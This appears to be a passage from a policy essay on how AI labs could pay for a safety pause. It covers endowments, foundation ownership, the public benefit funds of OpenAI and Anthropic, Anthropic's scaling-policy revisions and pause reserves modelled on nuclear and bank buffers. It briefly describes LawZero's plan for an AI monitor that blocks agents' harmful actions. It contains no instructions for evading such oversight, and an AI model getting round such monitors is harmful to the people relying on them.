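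Shareholders can still exert pressure through the share price. Suppose investors expect the lab in the example to grow quickly, so they value it at 100 times its annual profit of $5 billion, or $500 billion. If a pause ended that growth and they valued it at only 20 times its profit, it would be worth $100 billion. The lab could still pay every bill, but an employee's $1 million of shares would fall to $200,000, and the employee might leave for a rival.

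Some funding agreements also include growth targets, as Google's agreement with Anthropic does. A lab that lived on its profits could do without such money, but few labs will refuse cheap funding while they are growing.

If shareholders can elect a new board, they can use the lab's savings to resume training or pay themselves a dividend, so a profitable lab still needs something like a nonprofit or trust to protect its directors. A lab without a product needs this too, although its founders may be harder to replace because investors are paying for their ideas.

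### Which restraint gets cheaper

| Restraint | No product | Living on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Costs almost nothing while the lab has plenty of cash | Costs sales, and customers may switch |
| Keeping a model internal | Costs almost nothing until investors want to see a return | Gives up that model's sales, but older models still earn money |
| Stopping one training run | Uses up cash and delays the only product | Current sales can cover the wasted work |
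| Pause | Possible until the cash runs out, with little hope of raising more | Possible while sales cover the bills the lab can't avoid |

Having no product mainly reduces the cost of withholding a finished model, while profits mainly help a lab afford to stop building new ones. A lab that worries about releasing something dangerous might reasonably go without a product, as SSI does, but one that expects to need a long pause would be better off with revenue.

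A lab would also need to keep its unavoidable bills low. If it expects to lose half its sales during a pause, those bills should be no more than half its current revenue. For the lab in the example, that limit is $30 billion a year. Its other costs and the computing for its remaining customers would take $17.5 billion, so it could safely commit to about $12.5 billion of research computing. It currently buys $30 billion of research computing a year, so it would have to buy the other $17.5 billion under contracts it could cancel at short notice, probably at a higher price.

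## Endowments, foundation owners and donated money

Investors and customers can both stop paying a lab that holds back, but a lab with enough money of its own would need neither. It would run on patient capital, which is money from a provider who can wait many years to get it back or earn a return. The extreme case is an endowment, a gift that the owner invests and keeps, spending only part of the earnings. Harvard and other rich universities pay for much of their work this way.

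### What $10 billion a year would take

Suppose a lab has a $200 billion endowment, invested in a broad mix of shares and bonds that earns 7.5% a year, or $15 billion. The lab spends $10 billion and leaves $5 billion invested, so the endowment grows to $205 billion. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the endowment keeps its purchasing power, and the lab can repeat this indefinitely.

The share of its endowment that a lab can safely spend each year is the return minus the yearly growth in its costs, which is 5% here. Dividing the lab's yearly cost by that share gives the endowment it needs. Many endowments spend between 4% and 5% a year, and at those rates a lab that costs $10 billion a year would need between $200 billion and $250 billion.

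The leading labs cost much more than that to run. The Deep Dive (2026) reports, from leaked accounts, that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion in 2025. The table shows how large an endowment would need to be to cover several such bills.

| Yearly cost | Endowment at 5% | Endowment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $200 billion | $250 billion |
| Anthropic's research computing at its early 2026 rate: $19.4 billion | $388 billion | $485 billion |
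| OpenAI's total costs in 2025: $34 billion | $680 billion | $850 billion |
| Anthropic's estimated bills from late 2027: $135 billion | $2.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

No charity has this much. Harvard's endowment, the largest of any university, was about $57 billion in June 2025, and 5% of that is less than $3 billion. The Gates Foundation had about $77 billion at the end of 2024, which would provide just under $4 billion a year at the same rate. Norway's government has saved about $2 trillion from its oil income, but even this would fall short of the amount in the last row.

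The faster a lab's costs grow, the larger the endowment it needs. If costs grew by 5.5% a year instead of 2.5%, the lab could spend only 2% of its endowment each year, so spending $10 billion a year would require an endowment of $500 billion. If costs grew as fast as the investments, no endowment would be large enough. Anthropic's compute bills are due to rise by about 65% between the first year of its commitments and the second.

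An endowment is therefore much better suited to a lab that has stopped growing than to one trying to keep up with rivals. A paused lab might also not need the money to last forever. If it spent the whole sum, $100 billion would pay for $10 billion a year, rising with inflation, for about 14 years.

An endowment wouldn't by itself make a lab go slowly, because the directors could spend it on a faster training run as easily as on a pause unless the donor had restricted its use. Somebody would also have to give the money before the lab needed it, and nobody has yet offered a frontier lab anything close to $200 billion.

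### Companies that foundations own

Several old and successful companies belong to foundations. A foundation-owned company is an ordinary business whose controlling owner is a charity or similar body with no shareholders of its own. The foundation gets its income from the company's dividends and usually gives some of it away. These companies are common in northern Europe, and in Denmark they employ about 5% of the workforce.

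| Company | What the foundation holds |
|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (drugs, Denmark) | Less than a third of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes |
| Carlsberg (beer, Denmark) | Also less than a third of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes |
| Bosch (engineering, Germany) | About 94% of the shares but almost no votes, which belong mainly to a separate trust |
| Zeiss (optics, Germany) | All the shares |

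Bosch's arrangement is the closest to Anthropic's. The charity that receives the dividends doesn't run the company, and the trust that holds the voting rights has almost no claim on the profits. Bosch has worked this way since the 1960s, so a separation between money and control can last for decades.

Economists once expected foundation-owned companies to do badly. Nobody at a foundation gets rich if the company does well, and no rival can threaten bad managers with a takeover. The foundation also keeps most of its wealth in one business, which is riskier than spreading it across many.

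Most of the evidence suggests that foundation ownership doesn't hurt a company's performance. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the accounts of Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992. The foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those owned by individuals or by many scattered shareholders. A later comparison of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange found that foundation-owned companies did at least as well as other listed companies on risk-adjusted share returns and profits.

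*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues, used Danish data to test whether foundations take a longer view than other kinds of owner. The foundations rarely sold their companies, which replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other owners. The foundation-owned companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) put their lifespan at five times that of other companies.

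Lenders seem to regard foundation-owned companies as safe. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies in several countries, which found that foundation ownership was associated with lower credit risk.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the foundations may have started with unusually strong businesses. The researchers also took money from the kind of owner they were studying. A *Corrigendum* (2019) by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues discloses that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund the project behind the 2018 paper. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Thomsen of about 1.05 million kroner. The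 funding doesn't make the findings wrong, and it is easy to check in the accounts whether these companies borrow little. But independent researchers should repeat the comparisons of profit and survival.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The most useful habit for a lab to copy from Danish foundations is keeping debt low. Compute commitments work much like debt, so the lab would commit to less capacity than it could afford, and do so later than it otherwise would.

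Stable ownership and slow turnover of managers also carry over to an AI lab. But like the founders' votes at Anthropic, they protect a chief executive who refuses to stop a training run as much as one who stops it.

According to *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, the charters of Danish foundations oblige them to keep the companies they own and help them survive. Such an owner would support a six-month delay to avoid a scandal, but might well oppose a two-year pause that could put the company out of business. Long survival in the Danish data is therefore weak evidence that a foundation would accept a pause. A lab's foundation would need a charter that put safety above the company's survival, which is how one of OpenAI's directors read that nonprofit's mission in 2023.

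An AI lab would find it hardest to copy how foundation-owned companies pay for growth. These companies can grow slowly on their own profits, and their owners are in no hurry. Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count, had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public. If a foundation owned all of a lab worth $50 billion and the lab raised $100 billion by selling new shares, the foundation would be left with a third. It could keep control through special voting shares, as Novo Nordisk's owner does, but the outside investors would still expect growth.

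American tax law is a further obstacle. Since 1969 it has penalised private foundations that, together with their insiders, own more than about a fifth of a business's voting shares. The rule has exceptions and doesn't cover charities with broad public support. Even so, it largely ended foundation ownership of businesses in the United States, so a lab there would have few recent examples to follow.

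### When the fortune is the lab's own stock

Lab shares have already made some charities very rich on paper. This wealth carries wrong-way risk, the risk that an asset loses value in the very event it was meant to pay for. Someone who keeps their emergency savings in their employer's shares has the same problem, because if the company collapsed, they would lose both their job and their savings.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. Spending 5% of that $167 billion a year would come to about $8.4 billion, more than the Gates Foundation and Harvard could spend together at the same rate.

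If OpenAI announced a pause and its value halved, the Foundation's shares would be worth $70.1 billion. The rights could lose more than half their value, because they pay out only if OpenAI becomes much more valuable. Without the rights, the Foundation could spend about $3.5 billion a year.

Taylor announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Funding this from its shares would take about 18% of them at their end-2025 value, but 36% after the fall in their value. The Foundation has hardly begun to spend. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, although it held the shares for only the last two months of that year.

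A pause would therefore hurt the Foundation's charitable work, and the Foundation could do little to help pay for the pause because it would have to raise cash by selling OpenAI shares to investors who had just turned against the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that more than 60 organisations have joined a coalition concerned about whether OpenAI's charitable assets will serve the public. They are mainly worried about who controls the money, but how it is invested also matters.

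Selling some shares early would reduce the risk. If a foundation with $100 billion of lab stock moved half into other investments, a 50% fall in the stock would leave it with $75 billion instead of $50 billion. If the stock doubled, the foundation would have $150 billion instead of $200 billion. This is probably a good trade for a foundation that may have to approve a pause. The OpenAI Foundation could sell shares and still keep control through its Class N shares.

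### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund of its own. It put in 846,840,960 of its shares, equal to 5% of the company, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final prospectus.

| Share price | Value of the fund | Yearly spending at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $70.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
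| $41.50 (after a 50% fall) | $35.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

If a pause halved Anthropic's sales, its bills would exceed its revenue by $38 billion in the first year and $101 billion a year after that. If the fund could sell all its shares at $41.50, the $35.1 billion would cover the shortfall for about 11 months in the first year, or about four months in a later year. Selling so many shares at once would probably push the price down further.

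The money wouldn't really be new, either. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it has in effect issued these shares to itself, and selling them to outsiders would dilute the other shareholders just as selling new shares would. A company also can't use its own stock as insurance, because the stock is a claim on the same business that is in trouble.

The fund is also meant for purposes other than paying for a pause. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic does its safety research in-house and pays for it from the ordinary budget, which a pause would strain. The directors might argue that supporting the company through a safety pause was a public benefit, but paying cloud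 suppliers would be very different from the uses they have described.

When Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic disclosed some of this in its prospectus. Its board decides how to spend the money until it approves separate rules for the fund. After that, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah take over as the fund's managers.

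Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no stake in the share price. A pause wouldn't make Shah himself poorer, but if it halved the share price, a fund he helps to run would lose $35 billion. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by choosing a manager who has no say over its board.

The board may also add up to 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the share price rises by half, first at $124.50 and then at about $186.75. The price must close above the target on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the latest ten days must also be above the target. On the June 2026 share count, the first addition could be about 340 million shares, worth some $42 billion. A pause shortly before the price reaches a target could cost the fund that addition and part of what it already had.

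This design makes sense as a way to share the gains from AI, since the public gets more if Anthropic becomes enormously valuable. But it gives the fund's managers a reason to want growth. A fund meant to support restraint would instead sell shares as the price rose, so that it held the most cash by the time a pause became expensive.

Other promised donations have the same weakness. Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and its matching of employees' gifts together commit about 20% of its shares. Those shares would be worth about $280 billion at the offer price, enough to endow spending of $11 billion to $14 billion a year if the owners sold them and diversified. If the price halved before the sale, the proceeds would support about half that spending. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which are not legally binding.

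Many AI safety groups may soon depend on gifts of Anthropic shares. A pause at Anthropic would then shrink outside researchers' budgets just when the company most needed their help to find out what was wrong. Charities can protect themselves by selling donated shares quickly. According to the prospectus, such sales could lower the share price, so Anthropic and the charities have opposing interests in how quickly the shares are sold.

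### LawZero

Some researchers have tried to do without investors. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. It started with about $30 million from donors and a staff of fewer than 20 people. Its first backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. The Gates Foundation has since supported it too.

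LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to check AI agents' proposed actions, blocking any that it estimated were too likely to cause harm.

LawZero can hold back whenever it chooses, because it has no shareholders to sue it, no customers to lose and no large contracts for chips. If its researchers thought an experiment was dangerous, they could stop and lose little more than time.

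But that freedom comes with very little computing. Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on research computing in the first half of 2026, so LawZero's initial $30 million would have paid for about 13 hours. Bengio expected the money to last around 18 months, or $20 million a year. A single wealthy donor could fund that permanently with an endowment of $400 million to $500 million.

The small scale may not be a problem while LawZero is testing an idea. But Bengio has said that a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as capable as the agent. If the approach works, somebody will have to train a much larger version, and Bengio hopes that governments, donors or AI companies will pay. As with any other lab, a funder who pays billions for a large training run may then want some control over it.

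Donors can also stop giving, and some have wrong-way risk because they have invested in AI labs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested. All three made their first fortunes elsewhere, so a fall in AI shares wouldn't ruin them. A pause at a lab would be a greater threat to a safety nonprofit whose donors' wealth came mostly from that lab.

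### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind tried to get long-term funding from Google, which had bought the London lab in 2014. Over the following years, its founders, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, negotiated for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google would reportedly have supported the new organisation with $15 billion over ten years.

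The deal looked generous at the time. It would have provided an average of $1.5 billion a year, and DeepMind spent about £717 million (roughly $900 million) in 2019. The lab also wouldn't have needed to sell products or look for investors. A lab that might want to pause is better off with ten years of promised funding than with a larger sum that depends on growth.

The talks failed, and DeepMind told its staff so in 2021. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which now makes the Gemini models that Google sells.

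DeepMind's founders negotiated from a weak position because Google already owned the whole lab. Google could get DeepMind's research without giving up control, so it had little reason to agree. The lab also relied on its parent for nearly all its income and for its computing, which made leaving without a deal very difficult. The founders would have had more bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

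Even if Google had agreed, the $15 billion might have lasted only as long as the lab stayed small. At the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026, it would pay for about nine months of research computing. An independent DeepMind could have chosen to live within its $1.5 billion a year and fall behind the leading labs, but to keep up with them it would have had to go back to Google or find other investors long before the ten years were up.

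## Setting money aside for a pause

A lab is unlikely to get an endowment that could fund it forever, but it could save enough for one pause. A pause reserve is money that a lab sets aside and may spend only to get through a pause. Anthropic has come closest to promising one. In 2023, it said it would arrange its finances so that it could afford to stop.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of public rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised that if a model was about to become more dangerous than its protections could handle, it would stop training until it had better protections. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, it would work on the missing protections and keep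 supplying its partners with the models they already used.

Anthropic named no amount, account or deadline, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise. The directors may have known more, because a staff member had to report to the board every quarter on any failures to carry out the policy. Anthropic clearly wanted people to notice the commitment to pause, which *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, called "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

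The financial promise lasted 13 months. The second version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), omits it, and the list of notable changes at the end doesn't mention its removal. Anthropic still said it would pause training if its security fell behind. But in place of the financial promise, it offered only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and to run exercises to prepare for them. Warning staff is useful, because people who expect a pause may be less likely to quit, but it doesn't cover the lab's expenses during one.

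The second version also made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its rules. In 2023 it had reserved the right to do so in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its required protections if any rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar protections. Anthropic kept both this exception and the wording about expectations when it revised the policy in May 2025.

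### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause alone. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it would still delay its most capable models in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It would delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
- **All its close rivals have strong protections.** It would delay until its own were at least as good.

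Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a published list of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports. If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It said the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to build, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful lab stopped alone, the least careful labs would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral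 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Critics objected that people had relied on the old commitment. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in the post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought saying so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

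*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026), a critical essay, points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it removed it. The essay argues that investors who had paid for growth left no room for a pause. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because competition and the models' abilities grew over the same period. But it does show that a reserve would have been easiest to start in 2023, when Anthropic's bills were a tiny fraction of what they are now.

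Anthropic did not list a lack of money among its reasons, so a reserve would not have addressed its worry about rivals. A reserve would still help with the delays Anthropic says it would accept. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is right. The changes listed in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* do not include a new financial promise.

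No AI lab has publicly disclosed a reserve committed to funding a pause. Anthropic has a great deal of cash, but its board can spend it on more chips.

### Nuclear power stations

Owners of nuclear power stations face a similar problem, because they must pay to dismantle a reactor after it has stopped earning money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires them to show, while the reactor is still running, that they will have the money.

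Most nuclear plant owners pay into a trust outside their control. A formula sets the minimum amount, which rises with the cost of labour, energy and waste disposal, and owners report on the fund at least every two years. The rules are stricter for owners whose electricity prices aren't set by a regulator. Their trusts can't buy shares in the owner or in other nuclear operators, and the owner can't direct the daily investments.

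These trusts have helped pay for dismantling whole plants, including Maine Yankee, but they have also run into trouble. After share prices collapsed in 2008, the regulator asked the owners of 18 plants how they would deal with the losses in their funds. It later let the owner of Vermont Yankee spend some of its fund on managing used fuel, which the minimum amount does not cover, although the state of Vermont objected.

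The comparison with reactor decommissioning trusts is weakest on the decision to stop. Every reactor eventually closes, and everyone can see when it has, whereas a lab may never pause and its managers may have strong reasons to deny that they need to. A reactor's owner also has decades to fill the trust and a regulator that can insist on it, while a lab might need the money within two years and would be saving voluntarily.

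### Bank buffers

After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules made banks rely more on shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. A bank needs capital equal to at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, and a further buffer of 2.5% that it can use in bad times. The rules limit its dividends and bonuses while it is using the buffer. National authorities can require another buffer, usually up to 2.5%, and release it in a crisis.

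The Bank of England did this in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It cut the extra buffer from 1% to zero and estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The United States had never raised its own buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release.

Banks were reluctant to use their buffers. Researchers found that banks close to the limits tended to lend less, partly because they feared restrictions on dividends and a bad reaction from investors. A lab's directors might be just as reluctant to draw on a pause reserve, since doing so would reveal to everyone that something was wrong.

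Bank capital measures how much a bank can lose before it can't repay its depositors and lenders, whereas a pause reserve is cash set aside. A bank that runs short of cash can often borrow from the central bank, which a lab can't do. Authorities can also let all banks draw down their capital buffers at once, so no bank has to act alone.

### How much Anthropic would need

A twelve-month pause from October 2026 would have left Anthropic $38 billion short if its sales had halved. A reserve started now would have to cover a later, more expensive pause. From October 2027 Anthropic's bills will be about $135 billion a year, so the reserve it needs will depend on its sales by then.

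| Yearly sales when the pause begins | Collected over 12 months as sales halve | Bills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (no growth) | $51 billion | $135 billion | $84 billion |
| $100 billion | $75 billion | $135 billion | $60 billion |
| $135 billion | $101 billion | $135 billion | $34 billion |

In the middle case, Anthropic would need $60 billion for a twelve-month reserve. Paying staff in cash instead of shares would add about $4 billion, bringing the total to about $64 billion, or roughly a quarter of the cash Anthropic had after its share offering.

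Setting this money aside would stop Anthropic from spending it before a pause began, but it would not lengthen Anthropic's runway, because the runway calculation already includes all the company's cash.

The main argument against a reserve is its cost. If investors expect to earn 15% a year and the reserve earns 4%, holding $64 billion costs them about $7 billion a year. A lab can reduce this cost by signing computing contracts it can cancel. If Anthropic could cancel $30 billion of a year's computing, it would need a reserve of only $34 billion.

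A smaller reserve might cover three months, enough to fix one fault in a model. A twelve-month reserve would also give the lab time to renegotiate contracts and see whether rivals or governments would act. It would suit Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it is ahead, because a lead over other labs may not last much longer than a year.

The target should be a formula, as it is for nuclear plants. A simple one is the next year's unavoidable bills minus three-quarters of current yearly sales, recalculated every quarter. A fixed sum would soon be too small: the $38 billion that would cover a full year from October 2026 would, in the middle case, cover only about eight months from October 2027.

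### Who should hold it

| Holder | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, in a separate account | Cheap and quick to set up | The board can take the money back, and creditors can claim it |
| The nonprofit or trust that controls the lab | It already has a duty to the mission | It may share directors with the lab or depend on its managers |
| A bank acting as independent trustee | It gains nothing if the lab keeps training | It can't judge AI risks and needs exact instructions |
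| A fund shared by several labs | Each lab pays less if they are unlikely to pause together | A careless lab could use up the others' money |

A bank is probably the best trustee for a single lab. The lab could put the money into a purpose trust, which the bank would manage under written rules. Creditors couldn't normally take the trust's money, although they might challenge a transfer made when the lab was already close to bankruptcy. The lab's controlling body and an outside safety organisation should have the right to enforce the rules, because shareholders might prefer the trust to fail.

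### When to release the money

Anthropic's experience suggests that a test showing a model is dangerous would be a poor trigger for releasing the money, because a trustee waiting for such proof might never pay. Anthropic's models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

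It would be better to make payment depend on whether the lab has stopped training stronger models. Its chief executive, board or controlling body would declare a pause and give a safety reason in writing. An outside auditor would then check the lab's computing records to confirm that it was not training a stronger model. The trustee would pay one month at a time and stop if training resumed.

A lab in ordinary financial trouble might claim to be pausing for safety so that it could use the reserve. But it would have to stop training to get the money, which would make it harder to win back customers. It is more likely that a lab would fail to declare a pause when it should. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and one senior employee decided whether a model had come too close to a threshold, and both had reasons to hope that it hadn't. Letting the controlling body declare a pause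 as well would help, although the reserve could not force an unwilling chief executive to stop.

The auditor needs to be independent, and Anthropic already has suitable rules for the experts who review its risk reports. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve their selection. If the auditor is late, the trustee should pay the first month anyway, because the lab could lose much of its staff if it missed a payday. A mistaken payment would cost about $3.5 billion in the middle case, but this would be the lab's own money, spent only on its ordinary bills.

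### What the money may buy

The reserve should cover wages first, because staff can leave within weeks. Wages and other running costs make up only about $18 billion of Anthropic's $135 billion in yearly bills.

Compute commitments are a harder case. The reserve should probably cover them, but only the contractual minimum and only after the lab has asked the supplier for relief. Without that money, the lab might default and lose the chips that serve its customers, which would leave it with no revenue. But a supplier that knows the lab has money set aside for its bills has little reason to accept less.

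The reserve should also pay for the safety research needed to end the pause. Much of this research need not cost extra, because the lab would already be paying for its researchers and idle chips. The work would also give researchers a reason to stay. The rules should forbid spending on stronger models, new computing capacity, dividends and share buybacks. They must apply to all of the lab's spending, or it could pay wages from the reserve and use the cash it saved for training.

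### Investing and refilling it

The money belongs in short-term US government debt. Shares would probably earn more over many years, but a lab can't choose when it will need to pause. Shares in AI companies and chipmakers would also carry wrong-way risk, meaning they could lose value just when the lab needs the money. If the $64 billion halved in value, it would last about seven months.

Saving $64 billion out of income would take Anthropic more than eight years at the rate of the first half of 2026, when its cash flow was $3.9 billion by Mowshowitz's count. A share sale is a much better opportunity to set the money aside, and about 55% of what Anthropic kept from its November sales would have been enough.

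After that, the lab should add money to the reserve before it signs any large contract that it can't cancel. Under the formula, an extra $10 billion a year in computing costs requires another $10 billion, unless sales have also grown. Managers would then see, while they can still refuse the contract, how it would affect the lab's ability to stop.

The lab would also need to refill the reserve after a pause. It could accept a limit on new compute commitments until the reserve was full, much as banks accept limits on dividends. But banks' reluctance to use their buffers suggests that the limit shouldn't be too strict. It might be reasonable to give the lab two or three years to rebuild the reserve, starting when training resumes.

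### How a reserve could fail

A lab might count the same money twice. It could promise a lender that it will always hold $50 billion in cash and count its pause reserve toward that total, so spending the reserve would break the loan agreement. It might also include in the reserve a credit line that the bank can withdraw. A simple check is to subtract the reserve from the lab's cash and see whether the rest would pay for its normal plans. If it wouldn't, the lab will probably want to spend the reserve on those plans before any pause.

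The lab might also never declare a pause. One sign of this is a danger threshold that keeps changing as models get closer to it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, saying it had been difficult to define. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such changes are honest corrections. A yearly drill, in which the lab stops a training run for a day and the trustee pays that day's wages, would at least show that the procedure works.

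A board could redirect the money, for example by borrowing from the reserve or by interpreting "safety research" to include training a stronger model for safety tests. Anthropic's financial promise was easy to drop because the board only had to consult the trust before approving a new policy. Any change to a reserve's rules should require the consent of both the trustee and the controlling body, and should take effect no sooner than a year after the lab announces it.

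Finally, the reserve might be too small to matter. A lab could get favourable headlines by announcing a $1 billion safety fund, but in the middle case the money would keep Anthropic going for about nine days. A lab that is serious about pausing should say how many months its reserve would last and publish its assumptions about bills and sales.

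## Agreements with investors, lenders, suppliers and staff

A pause reserve does little good if others can claim the lab's remaining cash as soon as training stops. The lab can ask them to give up those rights in advance, while it is growing and they want its business.

| Party | Main rights against a pause | Can they sign them away? | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Vetoes, redemption, lawsuits | Mostly, but not claims of fraud or deliberate harm | Refuse to invest again |
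| Lenders | Early repayment after a default | Yes, for a time and at a price | Collect the debt later |
| Suppliers | Minimum payments | Yes, if the contract lets the lab suspend or resell capacity | Favour rival labs |
| Staff | Quitting | No | Join a rival |

### Vetoes, board seats and redemption

Investors in an unlisted lab usually hold preferred shares, and their contracts list decisions that need their consent. In the United States, many of these contracts are based on templates from the National Venture Capital Association. The templates include an optional rule that the company can't change its main business or leave its current one unless the investors' director agrees. A lab that stops training but keeps selling its models has probably done neither, but an unhappy investor could argue otherwise. A sentence in the contract stating that a pause is not a change of business would settle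 the question.

Vetoes over financing are more dangerous. Preferred shareholders can often block large loans and any new shares that rank ahead of their own, which are the two most likely sources of emergency funding. An investor with no say over the pause itself could still block the money the lab needs to sustain it.

A board seat gives an investor less power than it seems to, because the director's duty is to the company, not to the investor who chose them. A lab can instead offer an observer's seat, which lets the investor attend meetings but not vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until July 2024.

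Redemption rights let investors make a company buy back their shares, but Delaware law limits them. The software company ThoughtWorks owed its preferred shareholders about $67 million for their shares but had bought back only about $4 million worth. Delaware's courts ruled in 2010 and 2011 that ThoughtWorks didn't have to pay out money it needed to stay solvent. In 2017 a Delaware judge let a suit proceed against directors of another company, ODN, who had sold off businesses to raise cash for a redemption.

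These rulings protect a company that is short of money. A lab that had saved $20 billion for a pause could afford to redeem shares, so investors could take the savings by redeeming theirs. The lab should refuse to grant redemption rights, or get investors to suspend them during a pause.

Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists, and lose their special rights. Anthropic's business partners now hold non-voting Class N shares, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders' 50.1% voting block makes this harmless at Anthropic for now. At a lab without such a block, a supplier that disliked a pause could sell its shares to a fund that would vote against the directors.

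### Warning investors in advance

OpenAI was unusually blunt with investors in its 2019 subsidiary. It advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them they could lose all of it. It also told them the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to try, and could spend all its cash on research.

An investor who had read this notice could hardly claim that OpenAI had promised to put returns first. But it did not change what investors wanted. They still campaigned for Altman's return in 2023, and SoftBank still demanded an end to the profit caps.

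Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus of roughly 300 pages. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

The filing's cover also sets out the directors' balancing duty. Mowshowitz collects some of the filing's passages under the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks the company plays down how much it would pay for safety. A lab that expects to pause should give more specific warnings, for example that it may stop training for two years and that its sales may halve.

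Such a warning has legal value because US securities law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misled them about something important, and it voids any agreement to give up that right. Damages can be as much as the difference between the offer price and the later price, minus any part of the fall that the misleading statement did not cause. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, the theoretical maximum damages on the 1.127 billion shares it offered would be about $47 billion.

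A general warning that the lab might pause may not be enough. Courts have found that describing something as a risk that may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. If a lab has already decided that it will pause after its share sale, it would have to disclose that decision before selling.

### Suing the directors

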